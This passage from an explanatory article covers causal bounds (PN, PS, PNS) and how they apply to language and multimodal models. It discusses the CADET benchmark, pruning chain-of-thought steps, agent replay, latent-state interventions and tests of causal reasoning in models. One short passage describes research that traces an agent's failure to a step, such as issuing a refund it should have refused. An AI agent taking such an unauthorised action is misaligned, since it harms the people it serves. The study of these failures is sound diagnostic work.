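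The ranking depends on which fact we hold fixed. Suppose we hold fixed whether the bank *ran* a check, instead of whether Alice failed one. If she was not checked, making her a man no longer helps, because the bank rejects everyone it doesn't check. Recalculating the scores in the same way as the printed ones gives about 0.13 for gender and 0.16 for credit, so credit ranks first again. Urbaniak and colleagues' choice also creates a strange case, a man with bad credit who is checked and does not fail. PCI therefore gives the intuitive answer only if the analyst chooses suitable facts to hold fixed, and the analyst may need to know the intuitive answer to choose them.

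PCI also needs a complete causal model, including how chance enters at each step, while the Tian–Pearl bounds need only data. Several models may fit the same data and give different scores. Urbaniak and colleagues average over such models, but note that one could instead report the range of scores, which would be an interval, as the Tian–Pearl bounds are.

In *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, Haghighat and Janzing (2026) instead explain events such as technical failures by scoring a whole chain of events, from the initial causes to the outcome. Every event in the chain must have actually occurred, so an explanation can't include a failed credit check if no check took place. A chain scores well if its initial causes make all the later events likely, compared with how unlikely the outcome was to begin with.

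Their score has no separate term for necessity, which they argue is mostly implicit because a rare outcome would probably not have occurred without the initial causes. Rarity alone does not establish necessity, but a high score also requires the causes to make the outcome far more likely. If there is no confounding, this puts the lower bound on PN close to 1.

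## How are the bounds applied to language and multimodal models?

Language models and multimodal models, which also take in images or video, often solve a problem in several steps. Researchers use PN, PS and PNS to find out which steps an answer depends on. The main example is CADET, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and its collaborators. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* introduced it in September 2026.

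In one CADET task, a model has to put several images of a scene in chronological order. To do this it may need to locate an object, judge each camera's viewpoint, compare distances and detect motion. If the order is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the model is bad at ordering events or misjudged a viewpoint earlier. CADET therefore has a separate question for each step. The experimenters can put a right or wrong answer to a step in the prompt, or leave the step out and let the model work without help.

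CADET has 10 tasks, which the team split into 46 "unit tasks" (the steps plus the final questions). Human annotators produced over 33,000 questions for them. The team tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### The N-Score and the S-Score

Let x mean that the prompt gives the right viewpoint, x' that it doesn't mention the viewpoint, and y that the final order is right. The team runs every question both ways, so the questions are equally hard in both conditions. Exogeneity therefore holds for the supplied viewpoint, so the lower bounds on PN and PS under exogeneity apply.

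Write p for the model's accuracy with the supplied answer and q for its accuracy without it. The team calls the limit for PN the N-Score and the limit for PS the S-Score:

N-Score = max{0, (p − q) / p}

S-Score = max{0, (p − q) / (1 − q)}.

In the image-ordering task, supplying the viewpoint raises accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65. The S-Score is (0.65 − 0.27)/0.73, or about 0.52, so supplying the viewpoint would fix at least 52% of the failures. The same figures give an upper limit of 0.65/0.73, or about 0.89, which the team doesn't report. If one model had produced these figures in a single run of the task's 154 examples, the 95% margin of error for the lower limit would be about 0.11.

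The N-Score can't be calculated from the same two figures, because the team leaves all the other steps alone for the S-Score but supplies the right answers to them for the N-Score. The N-Score therefore measures how much accuracy falls when one answer is missing from an otherwise complete set.

In a task about counting musical notes, the perception steps have S-Scores of 0.51 to 0.59 but N-Scores of only 0.04 to 0.16. The team concludes that a model can make up for one missing answer if it has the others. But the N-Score is only a lower limit on PN, so PN can be high even when the N-Score is low. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.90, PN is between 0.05 and 0.11, and the step is seldom necessary. If accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.57, the N-Score is also 0.05, but PN could be as high as 0.72.

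### What the models got wrong

The table gives average accuracy over the 12 models for unit tasks that depend on earlier steps.

| Kind of unit task | No answers supplied | Right answers supplied | Wrong answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

When the models work alone, they are least accurate on cognitive tasks, such as counting or explaining what caused a traffic event. Giving them the right answers to the earlier steps removes 54% of the errors on these tasks, compared with 25% on spatial tasks and 28% on temporal ones. The models' weakness at cognitive tasks therefore comes largely from lacking information that the earlier steps should provide.

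Supplying only the most helpful answer gives 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. That answer is often for a step other than the one the model does worst on. In tasks with many connected steps, supplying the answer with the highest S-Score gives 76% of the full gain, while supplying the answer to the model's worst step gives 36%.

That comparison favors the S-Score by construction. The step with the highest S-Score is the one whose answer raises accuracy most, so no other rule could do better on the same data. Choosing the best of several noisy results also exaggerates the gain. The ranking still seems to reflect more than noise, because it is largely consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 between two models' S-Scores.

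### Wrong answers that help

In 10 of the 12 models, *wrong* answers to the earlier steps raised accuracy on cognitive tasks. Accuracy rose only slightly on average, from 0.41 to 0.45. The effect was larger in a puzzle where the model follows movement rules for many steps, working out its position and next action each time. From the 14th step on, wrong answers to all the earlier steps raised accuracy on the next action by 0.30, about as much as right answers did.

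These results contradict monotonicity for the comparison between a wrong answer and no answer, because a wrong answer couldn't raise accuracy if it never turned a failure into a success. Monotonicity may still hold for the comparison between a right answer and no answer, which gave the S-Score of 0.52. It would be violated there if a model got a question right alone but wrong when given a right answer. Average accuracy can't rule out such cases, so the team is right to treat its scores as lower limits.

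A wrong answer may help because the prompt also contains the question for that step, which tells the model what to look for. The team tested this on two models by supplying the questions without answers. Accuracy over all the dependent unit tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.74 when the models also had the right answers. Wrong numbers can also be informative because the team chose them close to the right ones, for example between 3 and 7 when the right count is 5.

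### Supplied answers and the model's own steps

The team argues for exogeneity in an unusual way. It says that nobody can reliably tell whether a model has solved a step internally, because the model may not rely on the reasoning it writes down. The only dependable way to put a step in a known state is therefore to supply an answer. The team concludes that observing a step in some state is the same as setting it to that state.

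This works if the "state" of a step means what the prompt says about it. It doesn't work for steps that the model solves itself, because the questions on which it succeeds may differ from the others. Suppose 100 image-ordering questions fall into two groups:

| | 40 easy questions | 60 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own viewpoint | Right | Wrong |
| Final answer when the model works alone | Right | Wrong |
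| Final answer with the right viewpoint supplied | Right | Right |
| Final answer with a wrong viewpoint supplied | Right | Wrong |

Accuracy is 100% when the model is given the right viewpoint and 40% when it is given a wrong one, so the N-Score for this comparison is 0.6. But whenever the model worked out the viewpoint itself and answered correctly, the question was easy enough that it would have answered correctly with a wrong viewpoint too. PN for the model's own step is therefore 0, and 0.6 isn't a valid lower bound for it.

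The general Tian–Pearl bounds give the correct value here. The model is as accurate on its own as it is when given a wrong viewpoint, so the lower limit is (0.40 − 0.40)/0.40 = 0. The upper limit is (0.60 − 0.60)/0.40, also 0. But using these bounds requires knowing on which questions the model solved the step itself, and the team says nobody can reliably tell. It also requires assuming that an answer in the prompt has the same effect as one the model works out. That could be false if, for instance, the model gives more weight to information in the prompt.

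The team acknowledges that its scores describe how a model responds to information in its prompt. But it calls the gain from giving the model right answers the "cascading" part of the error, meaning the part caused by earlier mistakes. Some of that gain could come from questions where the model had identified the viewpoint correctly but didn't use it until the prompt drew attention to it. The S-Score of 0.52 is a sound guide to the effect of extra information, but it doesn't show that misjudged viewpoints caused 52% of the failures.

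These models generate words partly at random, so a count would include changes due to chance. If the models were deterministic, the team could get an exact PS for the supplied viewpoint, just as the bank got an exact PNS from its loan forms. The random models of Watson and Beckers allow for these chance changes.

### Removing unnecessary reasoning steps

Exogeneity is easier to defend for a model's written reasoning, known as a chain of thought. A language model generates each word based on the text so far. If an experimenter inserts a step in exactly the words the model would have used, the model continues as if it had generated the step itself. This holds for each question separately, so differences in difficulty between questions don't matter.

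Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a similar assumption to shorten chains of thought. Their method first checks whether a chain leads to the right answer. It then goes through the steps in order:

1. Replace the step with a different one.
2. Have a model continue from there several times, avoiding the original reasoning.
3. Have another model judge whether each new chain is valid.
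4. Estimate PNS for the step as the share of new chains that fail.
5. Remove the step if this share is below a threshold.

This is an estimate of PNS rather than a bound. It is exact, even without monotonicity, if the original chain *always* gives the right answer. PNS is then the share of cases in which the answer would be wrong without the step.

But Yu and colleagues treat a chain as fully reliable if it gives the right answer once. If the chain actually succeeds 70% of the time and the altered chains succeed 30% of the time, the method would report a PNS of 0.7, although the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. In this case the estimate is an upper limit, unlike CADET's scores, which are lower limits. The estimate also depends on the judging model, which assesses the logic of a chain as well as its final answer.

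With the Qwen models, one version of the method shortened solutions to grade-school math problems from an average of 114 tokens to 27. Accuracy rose from 90% to 97%, but the method uses the correct answers while pruning, so this doesn't show how well a model would do on new problems.

A better test is whether a model learns from the shortened chains. With these chains as examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3's solutions to the same kind of problem fell from 157 tokens to 52, and its accuracy rose from 97.6% to 99.9%. On a harder set of math problems, Qwen-2.5-72B used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%.

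Yu and colleagues also trained small models on 1,229 shortened chains and compared them with models trained on the full versions. On the harder math problems, one model reached 91.7% accuracy with the shortened chains and 82.8% with the full ones. Another did worse with the shortened chains, at 78.2% compared with 81.6%, but used over a third fewer tokens. The method makes reasoning shorter, but its effect on accuracy varies. These results also don't test whether the PNS estimates are correct.

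Their abstract says the framework can add missing steps as well, but the algorithm they print only removes steps.

### Agents and model internals

In 2026, several papers applied similar tests to agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, and to the internal states of models. These papers measure the effects of changes directly and don't compute Tian–Pearl bounds.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the step that made an agent fail, for example by issuing a refund it should have refused. The method changes one step, reruns everything after it many times and measures how much the chance of failure shifts. Shah notes that the step that carries out a harmful action usually isn't the one where the agent decided on it.

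Such a shift gives lower bounds on PNS and PN. If the agent fails in 80% of reruns with the original step and 20% with the changed one, the shift is 0.6, so PNS is at least 0.6 and PN is at least 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Shah reports confidence intervals for the shift, but these reflect only sampling error. Unlimited reruns would remove that error, but PN could still be anything from 0.75 to 1.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the facts that a language model gives as reasons for a decision, such as which financial advisor to recommend to a client. A fact's necessity score is how often the decision changes when the experimenters change only that fact. Its sufficiency score is how often the decision stays the same when they keep that fact and remove the other changeable information. These scores can show whether the facts the model ranks highest are the ones that matter most.

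Some models reason in a series of internal states instead of written words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an experiment that sets one of these states to zero and measures the share of final answers that change. If the model is deterministic, this share is the exact PN of the state for the effect "the model gives its original answer". Because the experiment changes the model's own step, it avoids CADET's problem with supplied answers. But a state of all zeros may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and a different replacement could give a different PN.

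*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines concepts that are active inside a model both when it predicts an answer and when it writes out its reasoning. Removing these concepts lowers the probability of the answer, and keeping only them largely restores it. The paper therefore calls them necessary and sufficient, but it measures changes in average probability, which only bound PNS. For example, if removing the concepts lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.6, PNS is between 0.3 and 0.4.

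### Testing whether models reason correctly about causes

PN and PS can also be used to test a model's reasoning. In an early example, González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, asked models about the numbers from 1 to 400. The cause is divisibility by 3, and the effect is divisibility by 6. Every number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Of the 267 numbers that aren't divisible by 3, 134 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3, so PS is about 0.50.

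González and Nori asked each model ordinary questions about the numbers and hypothetical ones, such as whether a number would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3. They put the answers into the formulas for PN and PS under monotonicity. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505, both close to the true values. GPT-3.5 answered the ordinary questions almost perfectly but got more than a quarter of the hypothetical ones wrong.

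The formula for PN magnifies small errors because it divides by the share of numbers that have both the cause and the effect, which is only 66 of 400, or 0.165. If a model's answers wrongly imply that 5% of numbers would be divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3, its PN falls from 1 to (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165, or about 0.70. If the figure is 20%, PN falls to −0.21. González and Nori found negative values for some models.

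Monotonicity holds for divisibility by 6, but it fails for another of the problems, which asks whether the sum of three whole numbers is even. Making the first number even makes the sum even if the other two add up to an even number, and odd if they don't. Switching the first number between even and odd always changes the result, so PN and PS are both 1. The formulas give 0 for both, because half of all sums are even whether the first number is even or odd. A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore also score 0, so comparing scores on this problem is a poor way to tell whether a model understands necessity and sufficiency.

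A model's average can also be correct when its individual answers are wrong. A model might answer that every *odd* number would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3, and that no even number would. Every answer would be wrong, but the model's PS would still be correct, at about 0.50. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) therefore checks necessity and sufficiency case by case and reports how often the model is wrong.

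In a simpler test, a model is given the relevant probabilities and has to calculate PN or PS. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, got 45% of PN questions and 55% of PS questions right. DeepSeek-R1 got 78% and 80%. After brief training on worked examples, a much smaller model improved from 1% to 79% on PN and from 7% to 71% on PS. These models mostly needed to learn a procedure, and the test doesn't show that they know when the procedure applies.

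In an example from *WorldKernel* (2026), the effect occurs in 70% of cases with the cause and 50% without it, and there is no confounding. PN can then be anything from 0.29 to 0.71, but a Claude model asked for PN five times answered 0.40 each time. The paper says 0.40 is the value if the two potential outcomes are independent, but its own example shows that this value is 0.50. The model's answer matches PS under monotonicity, (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40, so the model may have calculated the wrong quantity and assumed monotonicity without saying so.
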